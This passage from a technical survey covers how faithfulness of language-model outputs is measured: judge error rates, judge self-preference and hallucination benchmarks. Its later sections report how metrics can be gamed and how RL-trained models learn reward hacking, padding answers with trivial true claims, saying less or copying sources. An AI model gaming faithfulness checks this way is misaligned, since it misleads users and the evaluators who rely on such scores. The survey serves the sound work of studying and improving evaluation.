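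The correction assumes that the human labels are right, though careful readers often dispute them. If 10 of the 68 "ungrounded" responses were really grounded and Gemini 2.5 Flash had passed all 10, its f would fall from 35/68 (51%) to 25/58 (43%), and every corrected score would change. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the responses being scored as for the labelled ones.

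### Do error rates carry over?

The two FACTS Grounding tests suggest that a judge's error rate does not stay the same from one set of responses to another. When Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge for the first version of the benchmark, it wrongly passed 32% of the ungrounded responses with the prompt they chose. In the December 2025 test, the published figures imply that it passed 48 of 68, or 71%, with the same prompt. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Both samples of ungrounded responses were small, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. If the second set came from newer models, their errors may have been harder to spot.

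OpenAI's o4-mini gives another reason for doubt. It scored 29.3% on the leaderboard, but with an average f of 42%, the judges should have passed about 42% of its responses even if every one contained an unsupported claim. The correction would therefore give o4-mini a negative share of grounded responses. Disqualification could explain the difference only if it removed far more responses than in the first version. Otherwise, the judges must have been stricter with o4-mini than with the 320 test responses.

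*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' errors on two models. The models turned small sets of structured data into sentences, and two automatic judges checked the results. Each judge caught 11 of the 14 unfaithful outputs that people found from T5-Large, an older model trained for the task. People found nine from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a newer model that worked from a prompt, and one judge caught one of these while the other caught none. The numbers are small, but an s and f measured on T5-Large would have been misleading for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

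A judge's errors can also vary with the condition an experiment is testing. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* found a small drop in faithfulness on altered data, 0.049 points, using Kimi K3 as the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which the researchers used first and which agreed less well with people, the drop was 0.177 for the same texts. Even Kimi K3 gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points on true data but only 0.16 on altered data. The difference between those two gaps is larger than the drop Kimi K3 measured, so the experiment can't show whether the drop is real.

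One way around the second assumption is to label some responses from each model being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method of this kind called PPI++:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other responses − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people pass 80% of a labelled sample, while the judge passes 70% of that sample and 72% of the model's other responses. If λ is 1, the estimate is 0.80 + (0.72 − 0.70), or 82%. The judge can be too strict without biasing the estimate, as long as the labelled sample represents the model's other responses. But people have to label a new sample for every model.

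### FaithBench and the hardest cases

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how difficult the test is. Bao and colleagues made *FaithBench* difficult on purpose. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and Vectara's HHEM, on summaries by ten models, and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, the published version had 750 summaries of 75 passages.

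Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, annotated the summaries. They labelled a summary "consistent" if the passage supported it and "benign" if it departed from the passage only in acceptable ways, such as adding the correct year, 2016. They used "unwanted" for contradictions and false additions, and "questionable" for cases on which people may disagree.

Bao and colleagues tested how well detectors could tell consistent or benign summaries from questionable or unwanted ones. RAGAS with GPT-4o did best, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 61.2% with a simple prompt, and the open version of HHEM reached 52.0%. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had passed as consistent.

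These results describe a worst case because the test mostly leaves out easy summaries, on which all five detectors agreed. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such questions is 50%, however good they are on others. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. The benchmark is useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases, but its error rates should not be used in the correction formula for an ordinary set of responses.

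### Showing the judge labelled examples

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve judges by giving them examples. Their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge other summaries of the same passage, along with the hallucinations people marked in them and the labels they chose. FaithBench has ten summaries of each passage, so the judge can use nine as examples when it assesses the tenth.

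The main test excluded the benign and questionable summaries. Without examples, the best prompted judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. With examples, it reached 84.0%, passing 176 of 203 consistent summaries and 74 of 396 unwanted ones, so s is 87% and f is 19%. At these error rates, a 20-point gap between two models would appear as almost 14 points instead of 7.

The improvement was smaller when the doubtful summaries were included and counted as hallucinated. Balanced accuracy rose from 65.2% with the FACTS Grounding prompt to 77.6% with FaithJudge. On RAGTruth, where there was less room to improve, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4% for question answering and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses.

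FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses HHEM. When all three kinds of hallucination are counted, FaithJudge reversed the human order in six of the 45 pairs of models, while the older leaderboard reversed it in 16.

The examples probably help by pointing the judge to parts of the passage that models tend to misread and by showing how strict the annotators were. The second effect makes the judge agree more with those annotators, but not necessarily with other readers.

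The main drawback is that people must first label several responses to every source. The method suits a leaderboard that gives each new model the same documents, but not a company that wants to check answers about documents nobody has annotated. A new model may also make errors that none of the labeled examples contain. Even with examples, FaithJudge flagged too few summaries by some of the models in FaithBench, including Command-R and Mistral, so its error rates differed between models.

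### Do judges favour their own responses?

A judge may give higher scores to text it wrote. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than other models' responses. On the public prompts, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own responses the highest score of any model, 87.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o both ranked them fourth. On the private prompts, however, all three judges ranked Claude fourth.

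Judges differed much more in how strict they were. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.8% of the responses by OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 50.2% of them.

Tamber and colleagues found a similar pattern when three models judged one another with FaithJudge. The table shows how many of each model's 511 responses each judge flagged.

| Responses by | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
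|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself above a model that both other judges ranked higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini slightly above itself, while the other two judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash above o3-mini. But o3-mini's hallucination rate ranged from 6% to 18% depending on the judge.

The usual answer to favouritism is to use several judges. If three judges come from three different companies, at most one comes from the same company as the model being scored. Averaging their verdicts dilutes any advantage but doesn't remove it, because a model from a fourth company has no judge from its own company. The second version of FACTS Grounding has judges from only Google and OpenAI, so any preference they have for their own company's models would put models from Anthropic or xAI at a disadvantage.

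Averaging scores doesn't make the judges more accurate either. The averaged s and f lie halfway between those of the two judges, so the average compresses gaps by an amount halfway between theirs. GPT-5 alone would shrink a 20-point gap to 8 points, slightly better than the 7 points left after averaging.

A majority vote among several judges on each response can be more accurate than a single judge if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each pass 20% of ungrounded responses, and their errors are independent, a majority passes only about 10%. If each passes 40%, a majority still passes about 35%. Judges also tend to share mistakes, which weakens the benefit. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, a vote among three judges raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth summaries from 84.9% for the best single judge to 88.0%, but lowered it on RAGTruth questions from 85.4% to 83.8%.

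### Does a good detector on one benchmark do well on another?

Tamber and colleagues also ran the same detectors, without examples, on four sets of summaries. AggreFact contains summaries by older models trained for the task, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The table shows balanced accuracy for four detectors that read the whole summary at once.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
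|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 1.0 | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

On AggreFact, all four score within about three points of each other. A developer who tested only on that set might choose HHEM 1.0 because it is small and cheap, then find that it does little better than guessing on summaries by newer models. GPT-4o beats o3-mini by 12 points on meetings but trails it by 6 on FaithBench. Selection may explain part of the FaithBench gap, since GPT-4o was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined what went into that set. The two models also used different prompts.

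*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Most of these detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers, or for patterns in the model's internal signals, rather than checking a text against its source. The study ran them on responses from four main models and measured the area under the curve as a percentage.

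No type of detector was best in every case. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA, a classifier trained on a model's internal signals, scored 93% on tasks that involve calling software tools but only 67% on XSum summaries. PRISM, another such classifier, scored 80% on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B and 60% with Qwen3 8B. On XSum, no detector scored above 70% with any of the four models.

The labels in *OpenHalDet* came from GPT-4o-mini, not from people, so detectors score higher when they share GPT-4o-mini's mistakes than when they avoid them. Some of the variation between tasks may come from differences in how well GPT-4o-mini labelled them. The study is good evidence that a detector's results can change with the task and the model, but weaker evidence about how accurate any detector is.

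Belikova and Rykov argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough. They point to differences in whether benchmarks label whole responses, claims or spans, in which kinds of error they distinguish, and in where the errors came from. Some benchmarks collect errors that models made in ordinary use, others provoke errors by withholding information, and others insert errors deliberately. A detector that learns to recognise inserted errors may miss natural ones, as FactCC did.

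Belikova and Rykov tested only ways of scoring marked spans and did not run detectors across benchmarks. They took 154 texts that several people had annotated, treated one person's marks as a detector's output, and compared them with all the words that anyone else had marked. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 when the score depended on the number of shared characters, and 0.75 when any span inside a marked region counted as correct. They propose the last measure but show that marking a single character in each region earns a perfect score, so they recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

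### Judges from 2026

The FACTS Grounding judges date from 2025, and several studies have since tested newer models. Because each study used its own task and scale, their results can't be used to rank the judges, but newer models still disagree with people often enough to affect scores.

*EJAI* (2026), a study of a system that helps people discuss the environmental effects of data centres, compared GPT-6 Astra with the much older GPT-4o. Pairs of researchers labelled 185 claims.

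| | Agreement with people | Claims flagged as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 13.5% |
| People | 88.6% with each other | 9.5% |

A judge that never flagged anything would have matched 90.5% of the human labels, more than either model did, so the older model, GPT-4o, may only seem better. GPT-4o flagged too few claims, and GPT-6 Astra flagged too many. Some of the extra flags may mark real errors that the researchers overlooked, but the study doesn't settle this. It reports scores from both judges.

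Claude Fable 5.1 was also stricter than a human annotator in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tested answers to geographic questions. The two agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 91.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. The study used four labels, and when the two chose different ones, Claude chose the more severe label 65% of the time. They still ranked the systems by error rate in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing systems even if it overstates their error rates.

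Matching averages can hide errors on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a policy assistant for students, people gave answers an average of 1.63 out of 2 for groundedness, and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67. But agreement on individual answers was only 0.40, measured by kappa. The judge scored some answers too high and others too low, and these errors largely cancelled out, which might not happen with a different assistant.

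Better models tend to make better judges. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Claude Opus 5 had the highest agreement with people on a new set of 108 texts, with a weighted kappa of 0.76, but it matched their score from 1 to 5 exactly only 70% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview had a weighted kappa of 0.56 on the texts that the researchers used to refine its prompt, but only 0.35 on the new ones. If they had tested it only on the first set, they would have overestimated its accuracy.

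Smaller judges also varied. For *Averaging Bias*, an annotator labelled 492 summary sentences without seeing the models' labels. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B's differed on up to 29%.

Judging is easier when there is a known answer to compare with. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of how well models recall obscure facts, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people on 90% to 93% of responses from each of four models, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. Its error rates hardly changed across the four models, as the correction formula requires. To check faithfulness, a judge has to find the relevant evidence in the source and decide what follows from it, so good results on known answers don't show that it will be as reliable at checking faithfulness.

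## Can a text pass the tests and still mislead?

Even an error-free judge would pass some texts that serve readers badly, because a faithfulness test doesn't check whether a text answers the question or includes the main point.

### Copying

The easiest way to write a faithful summary is to copy a sentence from the source document. Maynez and colleagues warned in 2020 that an entailment score "can easily be gamed", because a document always entails its own first sentence. They advised pairing the entailment score with a reference-based score such as ROUGE.

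Suppose a news report begins, "The council met on Tuesday to discuss the Elm Street library", and later says that the library will close in June. If the summary is just the opening sentence, SummaC scores it close to 1 because the same sentence appears in the source, even though the reader never learns about the closure.

Copying also makes it hard to tell whether a new summariser is really better. Durmus and colleagues observed that errors become more frequent as summaries copy less, so a summariser can become more faithful just by rephrasing less. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how far copying alone can raise faithfulness. One of their datasets was Gigaword, in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They drew a trade-off curve in four steps:

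1. They sorted the training examples by coverage, the share of a headline's words that come from the article, and cut them into four groups of similar size.
2. They trained a separate BART summariser on each group, without trying to make it more faithful.
3. Three annotators judged each summariser's headlines for 200 articles.
4. They plotted faithfulness against coverage and joined the four points.

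The summariser at the low end of the curve copied 50% of its words from the source, and annotators judged 72% of its headlines faithful. The one at the high end copied 87% of its words, and annotators judged 89% of its headlines faithful. A system improves on plain copying only if it lies above the curve. The last column of the table gives the curve's faithfulness rate at each system's coverage (the share of its words that are copied), interpolated linearly between the points.

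| System | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation, which drops training examples that the model finds very improbable | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE, which trains only on words that a checker accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE were both more faithful than ordinary BART, but neither rose above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support. Ordinary BART was almost 4 points below the curve, and the two methods closed most of that gap. Along the curve, their extra copying would raise faithfulness by less than 1 point. With 200 articles, differences of a few points may also be due to chance. On WikiHow, a dataset of how-to articles, DAE did rise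 above the curve.

Ladhak and colleagues' own selector takes one headline from each of the four summarisers and picks the one that copies least among those that a retrained version of FactCC accepts. Its choices copied much less than ordinary BART's headlines and were about as faithful. When human judgements replaced FactCC's, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, and their coverage was only 64%. The summarisers could already write faithful headlines in new words, but FactCC often failed to identify them.

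### Vagueness, refusal and padding

A score based on the share of supported claims goes up when a model says less or adds claims that are easy to support. The earlier answer about the Elm Street library had five claims, one of which wrongly gave the borrowing limit as ten books. The table shows how changing that answer affects its RAGAS faithfulness score.

| Answer | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
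| Original | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| "Members can borrow books" replaces the wrong limit | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Five trivial claims, such as "The library has a roof", follow the wrong limit | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| "The library is closed on Sundays", and nothing else | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |

None of the new answers helps someone who wants to know the limit. An all-or-nothing test would still fail the padded answer, but it would pass both answers that score 1.0. If the model declines to answer, there are no claims to count, so the evaluator has to assign a score or exclude the response.

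Padding can be hard to spot. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The response had both high precision and a high number of correct claims.

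FACTS Grounding disqualifies responses that don't address the request, which removes refusals and empty replies, but a vague answer on the right subject may still pass. Some leaderboards, such as Vectara's, report how often each model answers. The answer rate exposes a model that avoids hard documents, but it doesn't distinguish a useful answer from an empty one or show whether a refusal was justified.

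Another remedy is to weight claims by how informative they are. "The library has a roof" would get almost no weight, because it is true of nearly every library. But a rare fact can also be irrelevant to the question, and the facts about immigration law would probably keep much of their weight.

Checking an answer against a list of the facts it needs addresses this more directly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses such lists to test answers to questions about images. Annotators listed the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro met the coverage requirement in 68.4% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 46.1% and 44.1%, so a test of contradictions alone would have made GPT-5 look clearly better. This approach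 needs a new list for every question, and someone has to decide what is essential. The automatic judge of coverage also made many mistakes, with a macro-F1 of 72.3% against human verdicts.

### Omission

Suppose a medical report says that a drug lowered blood pressure, but that more patients died on it than on a placebo. A summary says only that the drug lowered blood pressure. The report fully supports the summary's one claim, so the summary scores 1.0 on RAGAS and passes an all-or-nothing test, but a doctor who relied on it could harm a patient.

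Judges usually have instructions to ignore omissions, so omissions need a separate measure. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence is consistent with its source even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details.

The usual approach is to reverse the direction of the test, extracting claims from the source and checking them against the summary:

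completeness = source claims that the summary supports / all claims extracted from the source

In the drug example, a source with two claims would give a completeness of 0.5. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that omissions in sensitive fields can do as much harm as false statements. Their paper, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, studies three ways to find missing content. The first splits the texts into short statements and tests them for entailment, the second compares answers to questions, and the third has a language model look for gaps directly.

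A completeness score depends on how finely the judge model divides the source into claims, just as a faithfulness score depends on how it divides the response. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 27B extracted an average of 14 claims from each article and GPT-4o extracted 22, so their completeness scores are not comparable, although the ranking of summarisers stayed fairly stable from one judge to another. The measure also counts every claim equally, so if the drug report contained nine routine details besides the deaths, a summary that left out only the deaths would have a high completeness score.

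Omissions are harder to find in long documents, because few people can remember a whole book well enough to notice what is missing. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, avoided this problem by cutting 16 novels, averaging 101,000 tokens, into pieces of 4,000 tokens. For each piece, GPT-4o drew up a tree of key facts, with a main theme at the root, supporting ideas on the branches and specific details on the leaves. It then wrote questions based on the trees. Eight models received the whole novel and answered the questions with short summaries. Six of them answered 814 such questions, and the other two answered only some of those. Recall at each level was the share of that level's key facts that a summary contained.

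The models had the most trouble with specific details, and results depended on where in the book the relevant passage was. Questions about meaning were harder than questions about the plot. The test used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may miss less. GPT-4o also wrote the key facts and questions and judged the summaries, including its own, which could have worked in its favour. Deng and colleagues checked its work against three graduate students and found over 90% agreement.

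### True claims in a misleading order

A text can include every important fact and still suggest something false. Suppose that, according to the source, a library lost its night guard in January, shortened its hours in March and had fewer visitors in April. A summary reads: "The library lost its night guard. Visits fell. The library shortened its hours." The reader will probably conclude that the library shortened its hours because visits had fallen, but visits fell after the hours changed.

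FActScore would split the summary into three claims, find support for each and give the summary a score of 100%. Only the order is false, and separating the claims removes it. A judge that reads the whole summary could notice the error, because the word "then" contradicts the source.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a benchmark of such texts, called MontageLie, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025). They started with 1,303 pairs of sources and summaries from books and television transcripts. GPT-4o mini divided each summary into events, and an algorithm shuffled them. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the ones before it. In one example, a woman leaves a man because he is violent, then goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke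 the violence.

The researchers measured the amount of shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / all pairs

The library summary has three pairs of events, one of which is reversed, so its shuffle degree is 0.33. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty, with shuffle degrees from 0.80–0.90, where nearly every pair is reversed, down to 0.05–0.15, where only a few events have moved.

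The table shows how well several methods separated correct summaries from altered ones. The scores are areas under the curve, where 50% is chance.

| Method | Average over the four levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| SummaC, trained version | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| AlignScore | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

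With the same model as judge, checking claims separately was no better than guessing, while reading the whole text gave a modest result. GPT-4o mini was the strongest existing judge tested, so the results don't show how well a current frontier model would do. FActScore would still fail with a perfect judge, because the judge isn't given the order of the claims.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to keep the advantages of splitting. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one against the source, and then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

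DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

The weight α is the share of extracted facts that are events. For the library summary, all three facts are events, so the score is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.33), or 0.67 instead of 1. On MontageLie, however, DoveScore beat a single reading of the whole text by only a point, and did slightly worse at the hardest level. It also checks only for errors of order, but a text can imply a false cause without changing the order, for example by leaving out the real cause.

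### Raising the score with empty sentences

Even a perfect judge would give high scores to all the texts so far. Real metrics also have weaknesses of their own. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for these in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, where they tested QuestEval, the trained version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another trained checker) and a prompt for GPT-4o mini.

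In one study, researchers trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features, such as how many words the summary shares with the source. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier was confident and right, and "hard" if it was confident and wrong. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC did much worse. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same features, although hard summaries may also be difficult for other reasons.

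The next test used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with small edits. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, and its score should not change when an edit doesn't affect the facts. QuestEval's scores hardly improved after the corrections. For most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to the uncorrected summary raised the score at least as much as correcting it did. SummaC, for example, averages its sentence scores, so a copied sentence can raise the average while the error remains.

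Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for words that raise a score without adding facts. For each metric, they found the word pairs most typical of the top-scoring fifth of summaries, which included "the document" and "document discusses". They added either the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" or a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document to other summaries. Scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as after a real correction. The phrases alone, with no summary, scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries.

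AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4, but 0.76 when it was followed by a sentence about the document that had no real content. The researchers chose this example for its large increase, but the average gains from adding such sentences were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones. A developer could therefore move up a leaderboard that used one of these metrics without making the summaries any more faithful.

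GPT-4o mini was much harder to fool, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements. In about 3% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a false one that the article supported. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time.

### Training a model to raise its score

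In reinforcement learning, a model writes many texts, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. When a faithfulness metric provides the score, the model can learn to be more faithful, but it can also learn to copy the source, say less or add padding.

An early example is Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained a T5 summariser on XSum articles with this reward:

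reward = (1 − α) × log P(the source entails the summary) − α × distance from the original model

The second term discourages the model from forgetting how to write an ordinary summary. The table shows the results with α at 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier used for the reward | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% |
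| Coverage (words copied from the article) | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 |

The classifier rated far too many summaries as supported, but it overcounted by about as much before training as afterwards, so the gain was mostly real, at least on the 100 articles that people checked. The summaries became shorter and copied more, yet people thought they covered the important points better. The fall in ROUGE matters less here than usual because most of the journalists' own XSum summaries are unfaithful. A version with α set to 0.2 kept a ROUGE-1 of 44.8, but people found only 39.0% of its summaries supported.

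Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward with three parts. They tested whether claims were true according to web searches, not whether a supplied source supported them, but the same shortcuts exist in both settings. If T is the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports,

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

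The three parts stand for precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. For the last column, GPT-4o chose the better answer.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
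| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with λ at 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best scores in the first two columns but also the worst answers, because the model had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the reward mostly fixed this, though it lowered precision by a few points. With λ at 0.1, the model wrote even more supported claims, 44.2 per answer, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time.

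When Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for precision alone, its answers did not become terse, perhaps because the reward divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus 1. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores only 1/2, while an answer with 20 claims, all supported, scores 20/21.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises short answers more explicitly. A judge gives a penalty of 1 to an answer that is sufficient but has no extra detail, 0.5 to one with some extra detail, and 0 to one that is rich and comprehensive. This discourages thin answers, but it also penalises a one-line reply to a question that needs only one line.

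Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded coverage of specific points instead. For each of 4,000 training prompts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash listed the points that a good answer should include, some required and some optional. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points add up to 0.2 once the answer covers every required one. The full reward is

reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × coverage of key points + 0.1 × relevance

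Grounding is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on prompts from FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges.

| Reward | Fully grounded responses | Key points covered | Factual sentences per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Grounding | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Grounding, number of supported sentences and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
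| Grounding, key points and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Key points | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

Rewarding a model only for grounding nearly doubled the share of its responses that were fully grounded, but the responses became half as long and left out more of what the user needed. In early runs with another model, responses shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones.

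Much of the difference between the trained versions comes from length. If errors are independent, these figures imply that the source supported about 92% of sentences before training and 95% to 97% after, whichever reward the researchers used. If the model trained on grounding alone had kept its responses as long as they were before training, about 65% of them would have been fully grounded, not 81%. Even the version trained only on key points seems to have made fewer errors per sentence than the original, but it wrote so many sentences that most responses contained at least one error.

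The training also had side effects on creative writing. A judge preferred Qwen's responses to those of a fixed comparison model in 20.8% of cases before training, 10.8% after training on grounding alone and 29.2% after training on the full reward.

A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gained coverage without losing grounding on the FACTS Grounding prompts. With the full reward, 77% of its responses were fully grounded and it covered 70% of the key points, compared with 76% and 42% when the reward was for grounding alone. These gains may be partly circular, because the researchers used the same judging prompt for training and for the final test. Roit and colleagues also had people rate their summaries, and those ratings showed that their gains were real.

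## How often do current systems depart from their sources?

Hallucination rates published since late 2025 range from about 3% to more than 50%. They vary partly because systems and tasks differ, and partly because researchers measure them differently. Some count claims, others count paragraphs or whole summaries, and some judges are much stricter than others.

### Summaries of supplied articles

Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, has ranked models since 2023 by how often they hallucinate when they summarise. Its leaderboard works in three steps:

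1. A model receives an article and writes a short summary of it.
2. HHEM, the company's own checker, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1.
3. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags. Refusals don't count against a model, but Vectara's list of the top 25 includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%.

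By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores on Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, and Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with 7,731 longer and harder ones. The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a manual on selecting a chip's boot mode. Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set, especially for complex or long articles.

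Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. The test used more than 7,000 articles, so the ten-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance. Several other models that reason before they answer were also above 10%, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

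Reasoning models may simply add more inferences. The leaderboard's prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", but a model that works through an article before writing may state a conclusion that the article only implies. For example, if an article gives a company's revenue as £40 million one year and £50 million the next, the summary may say that revenue rose by a quarter. That sentence follows from the source, so it is faithful by the usual definition, but it breaks the rule in the prompt. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *HALLUHARD*, arguing that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text.

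The checker may also penalise legitimate inferences. Bao and colleagues labelled acceptable additions "benign", but HHEM produces a single score, so the leaderboard can't distinguish sound inferences from inventions. This could explain the gap only if HHEM's error rates differ between the two models, since equal error rates would make the gap look smaller than it is. If the models were equally faithful, HHEM's false alarm rate would have to be about ten percentage points higher for Gemini 3 Pro's summaries than for Flash-Lite's.

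Length matters too, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and equally frequent in both models' sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need to be more than four times as long as Flash-Lite's to account for the whole difference. The prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, which still allows large differences in length, but readers can check this explanation against the average length the leaderboard lists for each model. A small model may also score well because it stays close to the article's wording, and readers couldn't detect this from the answer rate or the average length.

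It is also possible that reasoning models are less faithful when they summarise. To find out, people would have to label a sample of both models' summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. Outsiders can't easily do this because the articles are kept private to prevent developers from training on them.

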